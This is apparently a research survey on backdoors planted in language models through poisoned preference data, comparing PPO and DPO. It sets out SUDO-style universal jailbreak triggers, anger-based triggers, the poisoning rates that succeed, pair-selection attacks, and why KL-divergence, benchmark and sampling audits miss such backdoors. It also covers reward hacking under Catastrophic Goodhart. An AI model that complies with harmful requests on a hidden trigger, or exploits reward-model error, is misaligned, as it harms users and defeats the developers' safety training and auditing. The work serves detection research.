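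Triggered prompts were much closer to benign prompts than untriggered harmful requests were. The model usually began its answer to an untriggered harmful request with "Sorry", but it often began its answer to a triggered request with "Sure", much as it did for benign prompts.

Suppose the model starts every answer with either "Sure" or "Sorry". It starts with "Sure" 95% of the time on benign prompts, 1% of the time on plain harmful requests and 99% of the time on triggered ones. The divergence of the benign distribution from the plain harmful one is 4.2 nats, and from the triggered one 0.04 nats. An alarm that flags answers unlike benign ones would therefore flag correct refusals and miss the active backdoor.

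Comparing a model with an earlier version can fail in a similar way. Zhong and Raghunathan also measured how far the activations of five such PPO models had shifted from those of the original Llama 2 at a middle layer. They flagged any prompt with a larger shift than about 98% of ordinary user prompts. On one model this caught 97% of triggered harmful requests, but it also flagged 39% of the same requests without the trigger. On another it flagged 12% of the triggered requests and 72% of the untriggered ones. They conclude that safety training and poisoning both produce large shifts, and that the size of the shift cannot distinguish them. They instead propose a detector based on the directions of the weight change.

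The choice of reference probably explains part of the reversal. The original Llama 2 was not trained to refuse. If it complies with plain harmful requests with probability 0.99, a trained model that refuses them with probability 0.99 has moved 4.5 nats on those requests. If the trigger restores compliance to 0.99, the trained model has not moved on triggered requests. The same backdoor would show the opposite pattern when measured against a reference that already refuses, as in the "SUDO" example. An auditor who compares models therefore needs to know whether the reference came before or after the safety training.

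### Benchmark scores and the size of the weight change

A benchmark score is also an average over prompts, so a backdoor has no effect on it if no question contains the trigger, and almost none if only one does. On a test of 10,000 questions with 88% correct answers, one extra mistake lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, while the standard error is about 0.3 points. Most benchmarks also measure the wrong quantity. A multiple-choice test of factual knowledge does not measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so its score could stay the same even if every question contained the trigger "SUDO".

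Computing the norm of the weight change requires no prompts, which avoids the sampling problem. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights, so a large change can also make a small one hard to detect. Suppose the harmless part of fine-tuning has a norm of 10, and the backdoor adds an orthogonal change of norm 1. The total norm is √101, or about 10.05. Slightly longer training on harmless data could increase the norm by the same amount.

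A norm also doesn't show which inputs the change affects. The simplest change to a weight matrix is a rank-one change, σ**uv**ᵀ, where **u** and **v** are unit vectors and σ is the norm. For an activation vector **a**, it changes the layer's output by σ(**v**·**a**)**u**. If **v** is orthogonal to the activations on ordinary prompts, the output changes only on prompts whose activations have a component along **v**, such as those with the trigger. A change with the same norm but a different **v** could alter the output on every prompt.

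### A rare answer instead of a rare prompt

A small KL divergence can hide a second kind of rare behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a model that occasionally gives an answer that receives an enormous, undeserved reward. It writes the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the answer's real usefulness and *X* is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly the probability of large values falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e<sup>−tx</sup> with *t* > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

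Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any positive KL limit, some model reaches the target within the limit. They choose a huge threshold *t* and raise the probability of a reward above *t* to *c*/*t*. This raises the average reward by about *c* or more, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as *t* grows.

Suppose the chance of a reward above *x* is 1/*x*², and take *c* = 10 and *t* = 1,000,000. The reward exceeds *t* once in a trillion answers under the reference model and once in 100,000 under the new model. The average reward rises by more than 10, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.000015 at β = 0.1. If the reward were light-tailed, with a chance e<sup>−x</sup> of exceeding *x*, raising the probability of exceeding *t* to one in 100,000 would require a divergence of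 about 10 nats.

When the error is heavy-tailed and usefulness is light-tailed, the new model can be no more useful than the reference, however high its reward. This is the catastrophic case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. If instead error and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper bound, the optimal model's usefulness grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

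Current reward models do not seem to be in the dangerous regime. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for the larger reward model, also 16,000 texts written by a Llama 2 chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that a model could exploit while keeping its divergence low. Producing the best sequence in 1% of answers would take a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. The theorem shows only that bad models with a low divergence exist, not that training would find them. However, the reassuring result assumes that a reward model's errors are independent of usefulness, which is probably untrue of real reward models, so it may not apply either.

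A backdoor behind a rare prompt doesn't require such extreme rewards. In the "SUDO" example, a reward gap of 0.92 is enough, because the reward on the triggered prompts outweighs the full penalty there. A bounded reward function would therefore prevent the catastrophic case but not the backdoor. The two also require different tests. In the example with *c* = 10, an auditor who repeated one ordinary prompt about 300,000 times would have a 95% chance of getting a bad answer. Repeating an ordinary prompt will never reveal the "SUDO" backdoor, but a single harmful request containing the trigger word almost certainly will.

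### Estimating rare behaviour directly

Several methods try to estimate how often a behaviour occurs from far fewer samples than it would take to observe it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses in every test may still have an elicitation probability of 0.0001. The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds, then

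$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for large *n*, with constants *C* and *k* that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the evaluation. Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of 0.000001 and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.0001. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold steps shrink it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so among 100,000 prompts the forecast for the riskiest is about 1.7%.

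They tested the forecasts mainly on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. The method assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use.

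*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It needs a severity score for each answer, and the experiments used the answer's length and amount of repetition. RareTrap first uses a small second model's token embeddings to turn random vectors into 40-token prompts. It sends 1,000 of these prompts to the target model and keeps the tenth with the most severe answers, which sets a new severity threshold. Then it makes random changes to the surviving prompts, accepts a change only if the answer stays above that threshold, and repeats the selection. Each stage represents a one-in-ten event, so the estimate is the product of these fractions.

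In the run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000. At each of the first three thresholds, a tenth of the set passed, and about a third of the last set reached the final one. Multiplying these fractions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives about one prompt in 3,000. The run took 3,700 queries, and the same number of independent prompts would have produced about one such answer, too few for a usable estimate.

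Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap's estimates with direct sampling in four settings and found that they agreed, but they do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. The estimates also depend heavily on how the prompts are generated. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of an answer over 20,000 tokens was 54.5% when the model's own embeddings shaped the prompts and 0.9% when a small Qwen model's embeddings did. The researchers therefore call their results controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often such events occur in use.

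Both methods use the model's outputs, while Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also use its internals. They estimate how likely a model is to rank a given token first on inputs drawn at random from a specified distribution. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers, on tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established those probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, but limited each estimation method they tested to 65,536 model calls.

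Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution *q* that makes the target token more likely, then correct for the change by weighting each success by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is the original distribution. If *q* makes an input 1,000 times more likely, a success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, fits a distribution to the model's final activations. It splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. From 65,536 inputs it obtains about 4.3 billion synthetic activations and counts how many would produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition, and both were more accurate than naive sampling.

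*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisited the same small models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. A new method that moves through activations in stages, much as RareTrap moves through prompts, was less biased, but its estimates varied more. It relies on a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails of that distribution. In a backdoor audit, a false zero would usually do more harm than an overestimate.

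*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) addresses the other kind of rarity, in which the prompt is fixed and a harmful answer appears in a small fraction of samples. Its approach would help with rare high-reward answers, but not with an unknown trigger.

### Can an estimator reach an arbitrary trigger?

None of these studies tested a model with a planted backdoor, so we have to judge from how the methods work whether they would detect one. The small transformers had learned only to predict text. The other experiments used released chat models, which usually go through preference training.

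A backdoored model might differ from its matched control only when a secret three-token string precedes a harmful request. On all other prompts, it would give the same answers with the same probabilities. A method that uses only outputs would then return the same estimate for both models, up to random noise, unless one of its prompts contained the string.

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues fail this test. They extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts, and if none contains the trigger string, the backdoored model and its control produce the same curve. The method works for ordinary harmful requests because prompts that nearly succeed provide information about those that do, but an exact string may have no near misses. Jones and colleagues warn that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

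RareTrap could find the string only if parts of it already had some effect. If a prompt with one of the three tokens made the model slightly more likely to comply, and the score rose smoothly enough for a one-in-ten selection at every stage, RareTrap would need 14 stages and fewer than 13,000 queries to reach an event with a probability of one in 90 trillion. If the backdoor has no effect until all three tokens are in place, it doesn't change the score of any prompt that lacks one of them, so selecting prompts by score doesn't bring the search closer to the string. Real backdoors may lie between these cases, since partial triggers sometimes activate them. But an attacker who keeps the false trigger rate low also removes the partial effects that RareTrap needs.

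Importance sampling depends on finding an input that triggers the bad behaviour, which Wu and Hilton accept is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training. Gradients can guide the search only if small changes to the input reveal progress towards the trigger. For these reasons, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for estimation methods that do not need an example of the behaviour.

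Such estimates are possible in principle because the backdoor is in the weights even when nobody types the trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a case closer to a three-token trigger. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, an auditor who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately and multiply them. This takes about three million samples to estimate a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup>, while direct sampling would need about 10<sup>18</sup>.

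The auditor of a backdoored model does not know which conditions trigger the backdoor, and current methods do not reveal them. Quadratic logit decomposition only recombines activations from inputs it has run. If none of those activations contain the internal signal for the trigger, the recombinations probably won't either. Methods that model the activations layer by layer can miss rare behaviour for the same reason that average measures of drift do. The Alignment Research Center proposed fitting such models by minimising a KL divergence, and pointed out that this is an average, so the fit may ignore a feature that matters only in rare cases. Its 2026 paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, presents a method that beats sampling without running the network, but on simple, untrained networks with random weights.

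Even with a perfect estimator, the auditor would still have to choose the inputs and define the behaviour. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution broad enough to give every input the model could receive in use at least a tiny probability, which would include prompts about 2032 and any three-token string. A broad distribution also includes ordinary failures. Suppose the model complies with one harmful request in 10,000 without any trigger, and the backdoor adds one in 90 trillion. The total probability is then almost the same with or without the backdoor, so the backdoor's effect is diluted just as it is in the mean KL divergence. Wu and Hilton therefore require the bad behaviour to be defined so strictly that a model could never meet the definition by accident.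 Writing "I hate you" for no reason might come close, but complying with a harmful request would not, since clean models sometimes do that too.

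## How much poisoned preference data it takes to plant a backdoor

Random testing is unlikely to reveal a secret trigger, so it matters how much poisoned data an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. Published figures range from 0.5% to 5% of the preference pairs. Most of this gap comes from which pairs the attacker corrupts, although it looks like a difference between DPO and PPO.

### Through a reward model and PPO

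Rando and Tramèr were the first to show that false preference labels can plant a universal jailbreak backdoor. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 42,500 pairs from Anthropic's public harmlessness data, and varied the share of pairs that carried both the trigger "SUDO" and a false label.

The reward model learns the trigger first because it trains directly on the false labels. Poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, cut the smaller reward model's agreement with the honest labels from 73% to 42.5% on prompts containing the trigger "SUDO". Reversing all its judgements would have cut agreement to about 27%, so the drop was about two-thirds of a full reversal. The model's accuracy did not fall on prompts without the trigger.

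| Share of pairs poisoned | Reward model accuracy without the trigger | Reward model accuracy with the trigger | 7-billion-parameter chat model after one pass of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No general backdoor |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No general backdoor |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No general backdoor |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | General backdoor |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Stronger general backdoor |

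PPO trains the chat model on its own answers, so the model learns the backdoor only if a training prompt contains the trigger, the model happens to comply, and the reward for complying outweighs the KL penalty. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the reward model's prompts for PPO. Otherwise, the trigger might never appear during PPO.

Suppose the model starts out complying with 1% of triggered requests and answers each prompt once. PPO would then have about two compliant answers to reward with 212 triggered prompts, and about 21 with 5% of the data poisoned. The real models probably complied more often at first, since PPO with a clean reward model made them much less harmful, but the second count would still be about ten times the first. More poison also makes the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings, which widens the reward gap. These two effects may explain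 why 4% was too little for the chat model, even though the reward model's accuracy had almost reached its minimum. On untriggered prompts, the chat model's average reward stayed the same as the poisoning rate rose.

At a 3% poisoning rate, a second pass of PPO produced a backdoor, but a weaker one than a single pass produced at 5%. Rando and Tramèr take this to mean that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. The counts fit that interpretation, since the model saw the trigger about 2,550 times in two passes at 3% and about 2,130 times in one pass at 5%. But the weaker backdoor could also be due to the reward model, which was less thoroughly poisoned at 3%, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

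Poisoning only conversations about murder also worked at a 3% poisoning rate. The resulting backdoor worked on requests about murder but, unlike the universal one, had limited effect on other harmful topics. So the narrower backdoor takes less poisoned data to plant and is harder to find, because a test prompt has to combine the right topic with the trigger word.

For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned data in the supervised fine-tuning before PPO, although they state that the attack works without this. Supervised fine-tuning alone, with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts and topics. They attribute the generalisation to PPO. If they are right, the backdoors in most detection studies, which are planted by supervised fine-tuning, may generalise less than backdoors planted through preference data.

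### Directly through DPO

With DPO, the poisoned pair already contains the bad answer, so the chat model does not have to generate it by chance. The first update on that pair pushes the model towards the bad answer. One would therefore expect DPO to need much less poisoned data.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, seem to confirm this. They used the same Anthropic data and trained LoRA adapters for Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters. They report that 0.5% of the data was enough under DPO, against at least 4% under PPO. However, the 0.5% consisted of pairs selected for their influence on training, while Rando and Tramèr mostly poisoned pairs at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested random pairs as well, with these results for Llama 2 after five passes of DPO:

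| Share of pairs poisoned | Harmfulness (1–5, rated by GPT-4), random pairs | Harmfulness, selected pairs | Reward lost when the trigger is added, random pairs | Reward lost, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs, chosen at random, had no visible effect. Poisoning the same number of selected pairs did about as much damage as poisoning 4% at random by GPT-4's rating, and somewhat less by the reward measure. The longer version of the paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025), states that poisoning either DPO or PPO took about 4% to 5% of the data when the pairs were random.

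The 0.5% and 5% figures also come from attacks with different levels of access and different amounts of training. Selecting the 0.5% required white-box access to a model trained on the clean data, which an ordinary annotator would not have. The selection did not transfer well either, since the pairs selected for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma. The selected pairs also needed more than two passes to work. After two, GPT-4 rated the answers 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs. Rando and Tramèr got their 5% figure from a single pass of PPO.

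DPO seems more vulnerable than PPO to an attacker who can choose which preference pairs to poison. Rando and Tramèr also tried selecting pairs, using a different criterion, but their reward models hardly differed from those trained on randomly poisoned pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages offer some protection, but nobody has tested their selection method with PPO.

They also found that a lower β made the backdoor stronger. That fits the earlier analysis, in which β affects how fast DPO moves the model on prompts whose labels all agree.

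Planting a backdoor with a trigger needs much less poisoned data than making the model harmful in general. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without adding a trigger, they needed to poison as much as 25% of the data, even when they selected which pairs to flip. This is probably because the false labels conflict with correct labels on similar prompts, while a rare trigger has few correct labels to conflict with. The data filters they tried caught little of the randomly chosen poison.

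### Dose, spread and side effects

Models differ too much for a single threshold such as 5% to describe them all. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. The supervised fine-tuning data was clean, so the backdoors came from the preference stage alone. In one attack, 3% of the preference pairs taught a model to mention a particular name or subject, such as Tesla or immigration, when the prompt ended with "What do you think?". In the other, 5% of the pairs taught it to give worse answers when the prompt ended the same way.

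Averaged over four targets, the first attack raised the rate of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5 9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5 14B. The target mattered as much as the model. In Llama 2 7B, the rate rose by 4 points for Tesla and 96 for Trump. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

Without the trigger, most models stayed within 2 points of a clean model, so the behaviour was well confined to triggered prompts. The exception was Llama 2 13B, whose rate of mentioning Starbucks changed by 16 points even without the trigger. An ordinary comparison with a clean model could detect that change.

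Fu and colleagues also varied the dose from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the frequency of mentions, *f*, to the poisoned share of the data, *r*:

$$\log f = a\,r+b$$

For Tesla and Qwen-1.5 14B they obtained *a* = 154 and *b* = −7.36, so each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by 4.7. At a dose of 0.1%, the formula predicts only about one additional mention in 10,000 answers, which casts doubt on their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model. The formula also fails at higher doses. It predicts a frequency of 6.5% at 3% poison, where the main experiment measured a rise of 65 percentage points, and an impossible 140% at 5%. The fit supports a steep rise with dose, but a developer cannot use it to determine how much poison is harmless.

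The backdoor can also spread to triggers that were never in the data, because models can learn a cutoff in an ordered series and show the behaviour for everything past it. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues marked every prompt with a year, using poisoned preferences for 2024 and 2025 and clean ones for 2022 and 2023. Llama 3 8B then scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts marked 2020 to 2023 and about 27 on those marked 2024 and 2025. It scored 28 and 32 on 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data. Version numbers gave a similar pattern, though the drop in Llama 3 was smaller.

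This partly helps auditors, because a test prompt can activate such a backdoor without containing one of the original triggers. However, finding the poisoned pairs and blocking the strings in them may leave much of the backdoor in place.

A backdoor can also make a model's answers to triggered prompts less helpful. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the models' answers to these prompts were more helpful than the preferred answers in the dataset. A clean Qwen-1.5 14B won 58% of the comparisons, but the versions trained to mention a target won only 26% to 51%. Phi-2, in which the attack had hardly worked, did not get worse. Strong backdoors may therefore be easier to recognise once an auditor has the trigger, because the answers deteriorate in ways the attacker did not intend.

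### Does the choice of algorithm help?

Fu and colleagues ran the answer-worsening attack on Llama 2 7B with five preference algorithms. They used a reward model to measure helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared each poisoned model with a clean one. The table gives the average of the two measures, in points.

| Algorithm | Drop with the trigger | Change without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
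| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| rDPO, a variant of DPO for noisy labels | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| SLiC-HF, another method that trains on pairs | 28.4 | 4.6 |

IPO resisted the attack best, as expected from its fixed target. But it also changed most when the trigger was absent, nearly all of it in helpfulness, which changed by 21 points. Its backdoor was weaker and less localised, so average measures would be more likely to detect it.

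SimPO has no reference model in its loss but was no more vulnerable than DPO, so DPO's comparison with a reference model gave no visible protection in this experiment. The differences between the other four algorithms are small and may be noise, since only one base model was tested.

Baumann, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO, and questioned the robustness of all four. The attack aims to make the model comply with any harmful request, so the behaviour would be limited to prompts containing the trigger but not to a particular topic.

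### Triggers defined by a kind of prompt

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor meant to make the model comply with violent requests when the user also expresses anger, whatever the wording. They trained mainly with DPO and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the answers were harmful.

With 1% of the preference data poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 69% of violent requests accompanied by angry sentences from its training data, and to 72% of those accompanied by angry sentences it had not seen. With 10% poisoned, both rates were about 86%. Angry sentences about entirely new topics worked just as well, which suggests that the model had learned to respond to something close to anger itself.

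These rates overstate the effect of the anger trigger. Dutta and colleagues also trained a model with "SUDO" as its only trigger. At 1% poisoning, it gave harmful answers to 48% of the violent requests with unseen angry sentences, although its poisoned data had not linked anger with compliance. Those answers may come from the violent requests themselves, from a general weakening of refusals, or from anger working as an ordinary jailbreak. Only the difference between the two models, about 24 percentage points at 1% poisoning and 34 at 10%, is clearly due to the anger trigger.

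The same models also gave harmful answers to 24% to 28% of normal inputs, so they are fairly unsafe even without the trigger. Many more prompts can activate this backdoor than one that depends on a secret word, and users can activate it by accident. When Dutta and colleagues let a simulated user respond to a refusal with up to three angry messages, the backdoor activated 75% of the time. Testing with politely worded requests might miss it, but including enough angry, violent ones would probably expose it.

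The attack worked almost as well under PPO as under DPO. On Gemma 2B with 1% poisoning, success with unseen angry sentences was 57% under PPO and 62% under DPO. More surprisingly, the plain "SUDO" trigger also reached 62.5% under PPO at 1%, a poisoning rate at which Rando and Tramèr had found no general backdoor. The two results are compatible, because Dutta and colleagues poisoned and tested only violent requests, which is closer to Rando and Tramèr's murder experiment than to their general one. Dutta and colleagues also counted every harmful answer, including those the model would have given anyway, while Rando and Tramèr looked for a change in average reward. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how broad the target behaviour was and how success was measured.

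### The SPY Lab models

Several later detection studies use five public models from SPY Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the models were made for a contest in which teams had to find the triggers. Each is a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and its own trigger, a secret string such as "SpyL4bb" or "ILoveAppleJuice". The organisers poisoned 25% of the data, five times the share Rando and Tramèr had needed, to make sure every backdoor was strong.

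A clean reward model scored the answers, giving lower values to more harmful ones. The five models' average scores were between 1.9 and 3.3 without a trigger and between −5.1 and −12.1 with the right one. Random strings lowered the first model's average from 2.8 to −0.5 but had little effect on the second model. The first backdoor, the strongest, is thus less confined to its trigger, and a detector might flag that model because it reacts to odd text in general.

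The SPY Lab models were trained with PPO, although published accounts disagree. In their competition report, Rando and colleagues, who made the models, write that they used reinforcement learning from human feedback "as detailed in" the 2023 paper by Rando and Tramèr. That procedure trains a reward model and then runs PPO. Zhong and Raghunathan also describe the backdoored models they tested as trained with PPO, but *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes the SPY Lab models as trained with DPO against a weakened reference model. Because the models were trained with PPO, a detector's success on them is not evidence that it works on DPO-trained models.

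These models are also easier targets than a real attacker would be likely to leave. Rando and colleagues list how the poisoning rate affects detectability as an open question, and point out that an auditor will rarely have several models that differ only in their poisoned data. If they followed the 2023 procedure in full, they also used the poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning. The reference model for PPO may then already have contained part of the backdoor, in which case the KL penalty would have helped to preserve it.

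## Where the change sits inside the network

Researchers use "localised" in two senses to describe a change made by training. The effect may appear on only a few inputs, as with a backdoor, or the change may be confined to a few parts of the network, such as one layer or a few directions in the residual stream. A change can be localised in either sense without being localised in the other.

### Few inputs or few components

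Suppose a model with 32 layers refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99. Reversing the refusal takes a shift of 9.2 in the log-odds of complying, as in the earlier "SUDO" example. Training could put the whole shift into one layer but apply it to every prompt. The model would then comply with every harmful request, and a handful of test prompts would reveal the change.

Training could instead give each of the 32 layers a shift of 0.29 that applies only when the prompt contains "SUDO". This change is spread across the whole network but affects only triggered prompts. If the shifts add up, undoing the change in any one layer lowers compliance on triggered prompts from 0.99 to 0.987. An auditor who tested the layers one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

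Evidence about which layers a change sits in therefore doesn't show how many prompts the change affects. It is still useful for detection, because a method based on activations only works at layers where the backdoor leaves a recognisable signal.

### Swapping activations between two models

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, argues that preference training acts through a narrow band of middle layers. The experiment compared Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its chat version on 80 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes. Both models processed the same text, and Chaudhury replaced one layer's activations in the base model with those of the chat model. The outcome was the change in the margin

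$$\log P(y_w\mid x)-\log P(y_l\mid x)$$

between the preferred and the rejected answer. Chat-model activations increased the base model's margin, most strongly in the middle layers. Random noise had almost no effect, and neither did the base model's own activations.

In a second analysis, Chaudhury used LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to predict the effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 (counting from zero) had a nonzero coefficient. But that coefficient was −0.18, so a larger distance at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. The distances at neighbouring layers are probably correlated, and LASSO tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others, so the choice of layer 8 may be partly arbitrary.

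The reverse swap also fits poorly with a bottleneck. If the preference had to pass through layer 8, replacing the chat model's activations there with the base model's should have removed it. Instead, base-model activations barely changed the chat model's margin, which Chaudhury takes as a sign that information flows one way, from the middle layers to the output. The small effect of swapping chat-model activations into the base model's late layers is also puzzling. If a swap replaces the whole residual stream at every position, a swap after the last layer should reproduce nearly all of the chat model's preference, because only the conversion to logits remains.

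Chaudhury also reduced the activations at layer 9 to four principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and obtained about the same effect as with the full activations. The paper gives their share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 0.986 in another. A small part of the activations carries the preference if 15% is correct, but if the share is 98.6%, the four components are almost the entire activation and the result is little evidence about preferences.

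Chaudhury acknowledges that one model pair is limited evidence. The pair also doesn't isolate preference training. Meta's model card for *LLaMA 3.2 1B* describes several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO, so the swap combines the effects of all three. The experiment also had no trigger, so it concerns ordinary preferences rather than a behaviour confined to rare prompts.

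### When DPO is the only difference

Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, ran a better-controlled test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, with LoRA adapters only in a chosen block of consecutive layers. Before training, the DPO loss is log 2 (0.693). Training Qwen's first nine layers lowered it only to 0.692 on held-out pairs, while training the best block, layers 13 to 21, lowered it to 0.675. Llama did best with layers 6 to 16. Several overlapping blocks did about equally well in each model, so the results suggest a broad middle region.

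They also trained adapters in every layer and then switched off all but a third of them. The middle third alone kept 77% of the improvement in loss for Qwen and 65% for Llama. In Llama, however, the first third alone kept 50%, and two AI judges preferred answers from a model trained in all layers to answers from one trained only in the selected block. Middle layers seem to be an efficient place to apply DPO, but the earlier and later layers also contribute.

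When training can change every weight, the changes spread across most of the network's layers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after preference training. DPO left 81.4% of the weights effectively unchanged in Tulu 3 8B and 95.2% in the 70B version. The remaining changes were spread almost evenly over the layers and matrices, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. In the 8B model, the changes to the matrices had, on average, 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Rank counts every direction in which a matrix changed, however slightly, so a few singular directions could still hold much of the change.

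A DPO-trained behaviour can also depend on small shifts in many neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train four models to produce less toxic text. They then set selected feed-forward neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. Changing the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity lowered it only to 0.488, while changing four much larger groups, which together made up about half of all feed-forward neurons, lowered it to 0.278. Across the four models, the neurons most aligned with toxicity accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect.

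These experiments all concern broad behaviours such as helpfulness and toxicity. A backdoor learned from a few hundred preference pairs might be more compact, but none of them tested one.

### A harmless backdoor traced through the layers

The most detailed evidence about how a trigger works inside a language model comes from a test case built for research. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a family of French and English models with two harmless triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. In the model with 8 billion parameters, they worked in 98.9% and 98.3% of tests. The researchers planted both triggers in the pretraining data, so this evidence does not come from preference training.

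Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. They ran each prompt once with the trigger and once with noise in place of the trigger's token embeddings. Then they copied one component's activations from the triggered run into the noisy one and calculated how much of the switch to French returned:

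$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{noisy}}}{L_{\text{triggered}}-L_{\text{noisy}}}$$

*L* is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. A recovery of 100% means the component restores the whole effect.

The trigger consists of nine tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the activations at the last position. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger tokens at that position. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%.

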